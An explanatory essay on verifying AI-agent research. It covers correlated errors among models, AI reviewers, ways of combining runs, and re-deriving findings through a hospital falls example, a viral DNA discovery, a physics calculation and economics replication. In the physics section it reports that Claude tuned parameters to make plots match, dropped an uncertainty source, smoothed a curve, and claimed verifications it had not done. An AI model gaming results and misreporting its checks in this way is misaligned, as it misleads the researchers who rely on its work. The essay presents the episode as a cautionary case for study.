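A model from another company might not use the same filter. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

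A panel of different models therefore gives fewer independent opinions than it has members. Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

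Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 among leading models from different providers and at 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models make different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority vote of the three strongest models.

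Lower correlation helps less than one might expect, because two models can both be wrong by coincidence. If they have error rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 20 per cent and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8 per cent of the time. Replacing one with a less similar model that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent if the error rate stays the same. If the new model's error rate is 25 per cent, the figure is 9.5 per cent.

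In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found much the same in practice. They had pairs of open models judge true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When they read the verdicts another way, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

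Some of the errors that agents share may be mistakes in the answer key. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents judged whether 2,737 automated warnings about software were real security flaws. All four disagreed with the key on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one software project, where the key marks 5 per cent of the warnings as real and the agents marked 58 per cent. The code the agents cited looks exploitable, so the key may be wrong there. Without that project, all four still disagreed with the key on 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected.

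### Whether an AI reviewer helps

A second model can also check the first one's work, and it can catch errors that repeated runs of the first model miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had language models and two commercial tools review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, so a pooled review would be long.

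The benefit of a second model may come from using a better reviewer more than from using a different one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent, which was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found.

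*Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check their own and each other's answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if the answer was its own, even after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checkers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own.

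A model from a different family does not necessarily make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another family shared no fewer errors with the original judge. The pairing whose errors overlapped least produced the largest improvement, though the experiment compared only six arrangements.

The same model can still be a useful reviewer if it gets a different task. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a reviewer can compare several runs, notice that two give different values, and check the source to see which is right. The model did not see this disagreement when it wrote each answer. In the fracture example, however, ten identical answers would give the reviewer no disagreement to investigate.

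Before relying on a reviewer, the hospital should test it on correct reports as well as ones with planted errors, because the detection rate alone doesn't show how often it flags correct work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an AI auditor that caught 87.7 per cent of faulty scientific programs but also flagged 68.7 per cent of correct ones. When the instructions directed it to one step of the problem at a time, false alarms fell to 36.0 per cent and detection fell to 72.8 per cent.

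### Voting, averaging and showing every result

A hospital with ten answers has to combine them into one report. Majority voting suits a factual question with one right answer, such as whether a report describes a fall from bed, if the model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one. If a wrong answer is more common, more runs make it more likely to win, as with repeated labelling. In the mathematics test that Bay and Yearick analysed, at least one of 256 attempts was right on 88 per cent of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45 per cent. Voting accuracy had largely stopped improving after about 64 attempts.

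Voting can also be less accurate than the best model alone, because worse models get a vote too. A vote among the 15 models that answered the Colombian law questions was right on 84.3 per cent of them, while the best model alone scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Kohli found that more elaborate voting rules, such as weighting the judges by accuracy, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

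To get an estimate, the hospital can average the runs if they all measure the same quantity and differ only by small, random errors. The median is safer when one run may have gone badly wrong. Neither works for the six invented runs, because neither can show whether the 07:00 entries are real times. The mean of those runs is 12 per cent and the median is 11.5 per cent, but no run produced either figure.

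When defensible choices lead to different estimates, it is better to show all of them in a specification curve, a chart that orders the estimates from smallest to largest, each with its confidence interval. A grid below marks the choices behind each estimate, so a reader can see whether the high estimates share a choice. Miao and colleagues drew one from 4,392 analyses of whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and 71 per cent of the estimates were negative. Estimates tended to be negative when analyses measured immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country, and positive when they used new arrivals.

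The curve's value depends on which analyses it includes. Balaji and colleagues cite a warning by Del Giudice and Gangestad that a collection of arbitrary alternatives can become an analytic "black hole". Gao and Xiao, who analysed ten published studies, try to prevent this by having a second agent judge the proposed choices before anyone sees a result. It rated 952 of 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. An ordinary program then ran combinations of the remaining options. For one paper, the conclusion held in 58 per cent of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2 per cent of those that used an alternative. The typical cost was $56 per paper.

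These percentages are not probabilities that a conclusion is true. Ten nearly identical analyses count ten times, and the percentages omit any option that no agent proposed.

Miao and colleagues also use such a collection to judge a published result. Their m-value is twice the share of analyses whose results lie at least as far out on the same side of the distribution as the published one. A value below 0.05 places the published result among the most extreme 5 per cent. On the immigration question, 40 per cent of the statistically significant results reported by human teams fell in that group, compared with 16.7 per cent of the agents' significant results. This suggests selective reporting, but an extreme result may also come from a better method that agents rarely choose.

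In an open search, the hospital should pool the findings from all runs and test each one separately, because a majority vote can discard true patterns. Suppose that one run out of ten compares falls by type of bed and finds twice as many from beds with a certain brake. The other nine runs did not make this comparison, so they provide no evidence against the finding, but a majority rule would discard it. If each of ten independent runs has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a true pattern, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will report it, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that six or more will. The number of runs that reported each finding can help the hospital decide what to test first and, through capture-recapture, estimate how many patterns they all missed.

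| Question | How to combine the runs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A fact with one right answer | Majority vote, with the split reported | A shared error wins |
| An estimate that every run defines in the same way | Average or median, with the spread | The average falls between two groups |
| An estimate that depends on defensible choices | Specification curve | The list omits good options or includes bad ones |
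| An open search | Pool all findings and test each | False findings accumulate |

### Should the output be identical every time?

Some engineers would prefer to remove the variation. Thinking Machines, whose batch-invariant routines made 1,000 answers about Feynman identical, treats differing outputs at temperature zero as a fault to fix. The best argument for this is that identical output makes an analysis auditable. If a regulator asks a year later how the hospital got its figures, the hospital can run the saved prompt on the saved model and produce the same text, so any difference would show that something had changed. Identical output also helps engineers find mistakes. If they change one sentence of the prompt and the answer changes, they know that sentence caused it, because the answer would otherwise have stayed the same.

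*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against fixing a language model's output, because a single fixed output hides the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If a model gives the label "staffing" a probability of 52 per cent and "equipment" 48 per cent, greedy decoding returns "staffing" every time, just as it would at 99 per cent. The paper reports that models which looked perfectly reliable in single fixed runs often failed when the researchers reworded or reordered the prompt, and that rare but dangerous answers appeared only across many samples. Fixing the output also weakened methods that improve reasoning by sampling several lines of thought and comparing them.

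Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than the paper's title suggests. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical output is valuable for debugging and some scientific audits. They want the frequencies of different answers to be stable, and variation to come from the model's uncertainty rather than uncontrolled rounding. A deterministic server can provide this. The hospital could run its analysis with 20 different seeds, get up to 20 different answers, and reproduce any of them exactly when an auditor asks. It would be wrong to run the analysis once at temperature zero and take the lack of variation as a sign of certainty. Neither approach would catch the missing open reports, because the model excludes them with every seed.

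### What to report about the runs

Readers can interpret a set of runs only if the report gives the total number, including runs that failed or were discarded. Song, for example, ran 900 review sessions and excluded 14 because the call had failed. Song also excluded one complete run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, so the model might not have written them. Eight of the 14 failures came from one of the ten conditions, and that condition would have looked worse if the failures had been counted as reviews that found nothing. Song also published the main results with the failures counted that way, so readers can see how much excluding them matters.

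Researchers should write down their rules for excluding runs and for choosing among the rest before anyone sees the results. They can reasonably exclude a run because it loaded the wrong file, but not because its estimate is surprising. If they inspect only the surprising runs for faults, they will discard more of those than of the others. Bertran and colleagues, whose auditor rejected about a third of their runs, published results with and without the rejected runs. They propose that anyone publishing an AI analysis show the range of results from alternative analyses and disclose the full prompts.

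Researchers who ran an analysis only once should say so. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers more than 300 papers, states that it analysed each paper once and therefore cannot show how much the results would change if different agents repeated the work.

Bay and Yearick recommend giving the effective number of runs next to the actual number. This requires estimating ρ from questions with known answers, which the hospital could get from planted patterns or hand-labelled reports. Without an estimate, the hospital should give the actual number and say that the runs may share errors.

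In the invented example, the hospital could report that it ran the agent eight times with the same model and prompt. One run reached its time limit, and the hospital excluded another, under a rule set in advance, because it had loaded only 11 of the 12 wards. Of the remaining six, the three that kept the 07:00 entries gave differences of 22 to 26 per cent, and the three that left them out gave −1 to 1 per cent. Each difference had a standard error of about 5 points. The next step is therefore to ask the night staff how those times got into the form.

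## Re-deriving a finding without relying on the model

Re-derivation means reaching a reported result again from the raw data or from first principles, without relying on the model's output. It works even when nobody can repeat the search, because whether a pattern exists doesn't depend on how someone discovered it. To find out whether the falls recorded at 07:00 really happened then, for example, the hospital has to go back to the reports or ask the people who wrote them, since more runs of the model can't establish this.

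### What "by hand" means

Scientists use the phrase "by hand" loosely. A physicist may redo an integral with pen and paper, a nurse may sort a hundred printed reports into two piles and count them, and an analyst may write ten lines of code. The computer does the analyst's arithmetic, but the analyst chose every step and can explain why.

To re-derive a finding, a checker should write their own script before reading the agent's code, because it is easy to copy an assumption without noticing. Rerunning the agent's saved script is not re-derivation, since any mistake in the script will produce the same wrong number.

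A model can write the checking script if a person reads every line and tests it on a small file with a known answer, such as ten invented reports, four of which describe falls after a shift change. This is realistic only for short scripts, but a check can usually be much shorter than the original analysis. The agent's program may clean the data, make dozens of comparisons and draw charts, while checking one of its findings may take only a single count.

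### From a precise claim to new data

If the agent reports that falls "cluster around shift changes" and are 24 per cent more frequent then, the hospital first has to state the claim precisely. Its shifts change at 07:00, 15:00 and 23:00, so the claim might be that, among the 4,000 falls on record, the three clock hours beginning at those times average 24 per cent more falls than the other 21. Writing this down exposes claims that are too vague to test or that go beyond the comparison. For example, "shift changes are the main cause of falls" goes beyond it, because it implies that the agent examined the other causes and that the shift change itself is responsible, rather than something else that happens at 07:00.

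Next, the checker exports the records from the hospital's own system, without using the agent's cleaned table, and compares the number of reports, the wards and the first and last dates with what the agent used. This catches lost, duplicated and wrongly filtered records, such as the open reports that every run left out of the fracture count. Anthropic lists similar mix-ups in biology, where an agent may take a gene's position from the wrong version of a reference genome, in which the same number refers to a different stretch of DNA, or treat a partial genome as complete. For viral sequences, a deterministic tool such as gget virus can do the export. Going back to the original records doesn't catch errors staff made when entering them.

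The checker then recomputes the key number with independent code. In Python, a common programming language, this could be the whole script:

```
import csv

after = 0
other = 0
for row in csv.DictReader(open("falls.csv")):
    hour = int(row["time"][:2])
    if hour in (7, 15, 23):
        after += 1
    else:
        other += 1

print(after, other, (after / 3) / (other / 21))
```

The script reads the hour of each fall, counts the falls in the three hours after a shift change and in the other 21, and divides the first hourly average by the second. If a report has no time, the script stops with an error, and the checker has to decide what to do with that report. For the hospital's records it gives 600 falls, 3,400 falls and a ratio of 1.235, which confirms the agent's figure of 24 per cent. Recomputing catches mistakes in the agent's code and numbers copied from the wrong ward. It does not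 catch a wrong assumption that the checker shares with the agent, and here both have assumed that the falls happened at the recorded times.

If the two totals had differed, the checker should have compared the lists of falls that each program counted. The lists may differ even when the totals match, because a program that omits one fall and wrongly includes another still gets 600.

Reading individual cases is the step most likely to expose the problem with the times. The checker draws 50 reports at random from the 600 and 50 from the rest, mixes them, and reads them in full. About ten of the 50 reports from the 600 will give the time as exactly 07:00, and one of those might describe a patient whom a nurse found "at about half past two". If the night staff then confirm that the form fills in 07:00 when they leave the field blank, the hospital has to leave out all 120 of these entries, and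 the finding disappears, as it did in the runs that left them out.

Reading cases also catches wrong labels and misunderstood fields, but it can miss rare faults. If none of 50 randomly chosen reports has a particular fault, the fault could still affect about 6 per cent of all reports. Reading also cannot show whether a pattern arose by chance.

If the times had turned out to be real, the hospital would have tested the claim on new data. Next year's falls, like held-out records, would show whether the pattern was due to chance. But if staff still use the same form, any fault in it will affect the new data too. A different instrument avoids this. For example, the hospital's bed sensors might automatically record when a patient gets up, without relying on what a nurse types. Even if the sensors and the reports agree, the cause will still be uncertain. Patients may fall at 07:00 because they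 wake up and walk to the toilet, whatever the staff are doing.

Like rerunning the analysis, these steps cannot reveal a pattern that the agent left out.

### An unusual pattern in viral DNA

Outsiders can follow several of these steps for a discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, which occur in viruses that infect bacteria. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Next to the gene for this enzyme, the viruses have a partner gene and an array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing method, has a similar array, which stores the guides that direct it to its targets.

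In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they used agents because conventional programs search sequence databases only for features someone has specified in advance, so they overlook anything else unusual. A human expert can notice such oddities but cannot read billions of sequences.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The search took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, without human input. The agents collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 candidate partner families and wrote 19 reports for people to review. ART came from a side investigation, in which an agent examining the DNA next to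 an unusual enzyme gene noted that repeats were visible "by eye". Before submitting a report, the agent counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same layout, and searched published papers for earlier descriptions.

The same model did all of this, but the repeats are in the sequence, so they are easy to re-derive without it. A person can write a script that shifts a copy of the sequence by some number of letters and counts how many letters match the original. ART's repeats come in units of about 200 letters. Suppose an array has ten such units, each with 40 letters that repeat exactly from unit to unit and 160 that are unrelated. With a shift of 200, the script compares 1,800 pairs of letters. DNA has four letters, so in unrelated DNA with equal shares of each, about a quarter of the pairs, or 450, would match by chance. In the array, all 40 repeated letters match and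 so do about 40 of the other 160, so about 720 of the 1,800 pairs match. That is nearly 15 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. A shift that doesn't line up the units, such as 150, would produce only about 450 matches per 1,800 pairs.

This check shows that the array is in the database, but not that a virus uses it. To test that, biologists needed to measure RNA, because cells and viruses use a stretch of DNA by first copying it into RNA, a step called expression. Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory tests that the array is expressed as a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin also reports that in published data from a virus of *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Other researchers can analyse the published data without Anthropic's laboratory. The RNA measurements also make it less likely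 that the repeats are only an error in the stored DNA sequence, since such an error would not easily explain why infected bacteria contain matching RNAs.

The claims in the announcement have very different levels of support. Expression doesn't show function, since cells also make RNA that does nothing useful. Yoon and colleagues have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. Biologists could test whether the purified enzyme copies the RNAs into DNA, and whether a virus without the gene grows less well.

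| Claim | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene | The DNA sequence | Anyone with the sequence can check |
| The array is expressed | Laboratory tests and published RNA data | Shown |
| The enzyme acts on the RNAs | None so far | Open |
| ART could become a tool for editing DNA | Resemblance to a few known systems that cut, copy or paste DNA | Speculative |
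| Nobody had noticed the array before | A search of the literature | Disputed |

Constantin describes a single campaign. One success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 2.5 to 100 per cent, so it gives little idea how often a fresh campaign would find ART. The find also depended on one agent's decision to read the raw DNA beside one enzyme, and agents in another campaign might choose differently. This uncertainty doesn't weaken the evidence for the repeats, but it does make it harder to conclude that the database contains no other systems of this kind, because that depends on how reliably the agents notice them. Running several more campaigns on a copy of the database with invented arrays planted in it would give an estimate of that reliability.

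### What an earlier finding would add

A literature search can support the claim that nobody had noticed the array before, but only for published work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes the same viral signatures. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes him telling CNN in an interview, "It is essentially the same finding." According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), his team had studied the same enzymes for four years.

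Mestre had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. It is unclear whether this work influenced the discovery. According to Recul, Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment. In its announcement, the company credits Claude with an autonomous discovery that needed "only high-level direction from our scientists".

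An earlier finding would add little evidence that the repeats exist, because anyone can check the sequence. It would add more support for the interpretation. To describe ART as a system, researchers have to judge that the enzyme, the partner gene and the array belong together, but neighbouring genes can be unrelated. Two teams would be less likely to make the same mistake if they reached this judgement independently. Any experiments on other viruses or with other methods would be even more valuable, but outsiders cannot compare the two bodies of work until Mestre publishes his.

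A separate finding would also affect what the case shows about AI, though not whether the pattern is real. If Claude had no access to the Copenhagen work, the discovery is good evidence that agents can recognise an unexpected pattern. But if Claude had learned about these systems from Mestre's work by any route, the discovery would be partly recall.

Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly, and that signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. Both suggest that Claude could detect the repeats in the sequence itself. They don't rule out prior knowledge, which could have led Claude to give the repeats more attention without appearing in the transcript. Planting an invented array beside an unrelated gene would be a better test, because that array could not have been in any model's training data.

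The transcripts also cannot show how much human expertise went into choosing the target and designing the agents' instructions. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. The dispute is therefore about who deserves credit and what the agents can do alone, and repeating the check on the DNA cannot settle it.

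### A physics calculation with errors in it

A theoretical calculation has no raw records to check, so a checker has to follow the reasoning. Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz did this in December 2025 when he guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and let himself write prompts but not edit files.

When electrons collide with their antiparticles, a spray of particles flies out. Physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter. The usual approximations break down at one kink in its distribution, and the project was to correct the prediction there. After three days, Claude had completed 65 of the 102 planned tasks and written a 20-page draft. The equations seemed right and the plots matched expectations.

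When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. In a later version, Claude drew an uncertainty band that was supposed to combine three sources of uncertainty. It had left out one source because that source seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

The most serious error was in the central formula, which splits the problem into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, so Schwartz did not immediately notice the error, and he needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude where the error was, Claude derived a new formula and corrected the results. Recomputing the later steps would not have revealed the mistake, because they followed correctly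 from a wrong formula, just as the hospital's 24 per cent followed from wrong times.

Physicists have standard ways to test a formula without repeating the whole derivation. One is to look at a limit in which the answer is already known. Suppose that a calculation gives

exp(−aL²) = 1 − aL² + a²L⁴ / 2 − …

where a measures the strength of an interaction and L is a quantity that becomes large near the kink. A simpler calculation, valid when a is small, gives the second term directly. If it gives −2aL² instead of −aL², at least one of the calculations is wrong. If the terms agree, the later ones may still contain errors. Schwartz took Claude through several standard checks, including this kind of comparison, and each one revealed bugs in the equations or the code.

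A check is useful only if it can fail when the finding is wrong. Claude once replaced a formula with a simple product of two factors. When the second factor is 1, the product equals the first factor, so a comparison in that case will succeed even if the formula is wrong everywhere else. Claude also wrote documents that supposedly verified its formulas but used coefficients that did not appear in the paper.

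Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. Agreement among the three models was usually a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed terms, which fits the evidence that models from different companies share errors.

The corrected plot looked similar to the one with the faked uncertainty band, and a reader who compared either plot with what physicists expected would have accepted it. This was a single project with a model that is now old, and newer models may make fewer such errors, but it shows why a plausible result is poor evidence that the derivation behind it is correct.

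### Formulas and proofs that anyone can check

A mathematical result can be much easier to check than to find. In a February 2026 roundup, Anthropic describes how physicists calculated by hand the interactions of small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the lengthy results, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2 then derived the same formula and wrote a proof in about 12 hours. The formula also agreed with two known results, including a recursion relation that gives the answer for each number of gluons from the answers for smaller numbers.

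A pattern in small cases is not enough. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A recursion relation can cover all cases at once. Suppose that a model proposes that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The formula is right for n = 1. Moving from n − 1 to n adds the odd number 2n − 1, and

n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1

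so if the formula holds for one value of n, it holds for the next. Anyone can verify this in a minute, whether the model found the formula by reasoning, from memory or by guessing a thousand times.

Long proofs take people much more time to check, and a referee may overlook a gap. Mathematicians can instead write a proof in a proof assistant such as Lean, which requires a formal statement of the theorem and a justification for every step. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel is deterministic, and its check doesn't depend on how anyone found the steps. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Schwartz cites for its silver-medal result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes its proofs in Lean. It can try any number of steps that lead nowhere without affecting the validity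 of the finished proof.

A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so Lean will accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although the answer in ordinary arithmetic is −1. The proof is correct, but a reader who overlooks Lean's definition will misunderstand the theorem. A person must also check that the proof relies only on accepted axioms. Both checks involve only a few lines, even though the proof may be many thousands of lines long.

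Mathematicians can also prove that no other examples exist, which an open search through data cannot do. Euclid's *Elements* ends with an argument that there are only five regular solids, and anyone who accepts it can ignore how hard people searched for a sixth. Without such a proof, a model's failure to find another example is a null result, and its weight as evidence depends on the sensitivity of the search.

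A proof assistant could verify that a statistical formula follows from its assumptions, but it cannot confirm that a patient fell at 07:00. The hospital would have to check the assumptions against its own records.

### How far a program can do the checking

Much of re-derivation is routine enough to automate. Schwartz has since worked with two economists on a language-model workflow that checks published research. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports the results for 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that economists publish with their articles, from five leading journals. The workflow reruns the calculations and compares the results with the published numbers. For 3,460 of the packages (78 per cent), it flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices. Schwartz did this work as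 a contractor for Anthropic.

A flagged article may still be correct. The package may lack a file or need an older version of some software, or the model may have matched a calculation to the wrong table. Schwartz and colleagues try to reproduce an article partly to check that the workflow has interpreted its code and methods correctly. They use what they learn from individual cases to improve the workflow, then apply the improvements to the other articles. They also note that the calculations for the appendices are less complete. The number of flagged articles may therefore change, and correcting individual cases isn't enough to determine what share of the remaining flags are false.

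Even a low error rate could produce many false flags, because each article contains many numbers. If an article has 200 numbers, all correct, and the workflow has a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag. Economists can best measure the problem by re-deriving the numbers behind a random sample of flags. If 170 out of 200 turned out to be real discrepancies, about 80 to 90 per cent of all flags would probably be real. They should also check a sample of unflagged numbers, since the workflow can miss discrepancies.

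The workflow also tests how much a result depends on a small part of the data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100 per cent. An estimate of 2, for example, would have to fall below 0 or rise above 4. An article may report dozens of estimates, some close to zero, and a large change in one is enough to count the article, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the articles have fragile conclusions. The test would have exposed the hospital ward whose size created an apparent relation between overtime and falls.

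In 1,324 articles, the workflow found a mathematically different way to do a calculation, such as an exact formula in place of an approximation. The aim was mostly speed and accuracy, but the new method can also be used to check the original. Getting the same number from two different methods is stronger evidence than getting it by running one program twice, because the two methods are less likely to contain the same mistake.

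All of these tests start from the authors' own package. If the authors downloaded the wrong records, the workflow will probably still reproduce their results. Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Muravyev that started from the underlying databases instead. It used a language-model pipeline to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles, then re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original period. Automation can therefore extend to raw records and new data when both are already in a database. It could not do so for ART, because human scientists had to run the experiments.

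Automated checking is most reliable when a program can decide the result, for example by comparing two numbers, counting records or checking the steps of a proof. A model can suggest these checks and write the code for them, but checking is less reliable when the model itself has to decide whether a result is right. Claude, for example, told Schwartz that it had verified things it had not checked. The hospital can test whether an automated check covers a number by changing that number in a correct report and seeing whether the check fails.

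### The cost of checking

Agents have made searching much faster, but they have not sped up some kinds of checking. The search that found ART took less than a day, while finding out what the system does will require further laboratory experiments. Recul quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who says that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. If a hospital's agent produces 20 findings a week and the staff can check five, the backlog grows by 15 a week, and a faster agent would make it grow more quickly.

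Automated checks can also add to the backlog. An economist who spent one hour on each of the 3,460 flagged articles would need nearly two years of full-time work.

Schwartz's project shows that using a model can save time even when checking its work takes most of the project. Claude produced the first draft in three days, and correcting it took most of the rest of the two-week project. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI. Once he named a standard cross-check, Claude could carry it out in about five minutes, while a student who didn't know the method might have taken two weeks. The checking was limited by Schwartz's knowledge of which checks to request and his ability to recognise a wrong formula.

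Doing the fastest check first can save time. Suppose the hospital has 40 findings, and for each one, recomputing it takes 15 minutes and reading 100 reports takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Recomputing all 40 takes 10 hours. If this eliminates ten, reading the reports for the other 30 takes 100 hours instead of 133. The hospital can then reserve the slowest test, on new data or with a different instrument, for findings that pass both checks and would change how it treats patients.

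How much checking a finding needs also depends on what the hospital will do with it. A recount may be enough if the finding will only be discussed at the next ward meeting, where nurses can say whether the pattern matches what they see. Before the hospital reorganises its night shifts, it should complete every step, including the test on new data. The hospital will probably never have time to check some findings, and its report should list those separately as unchecked.
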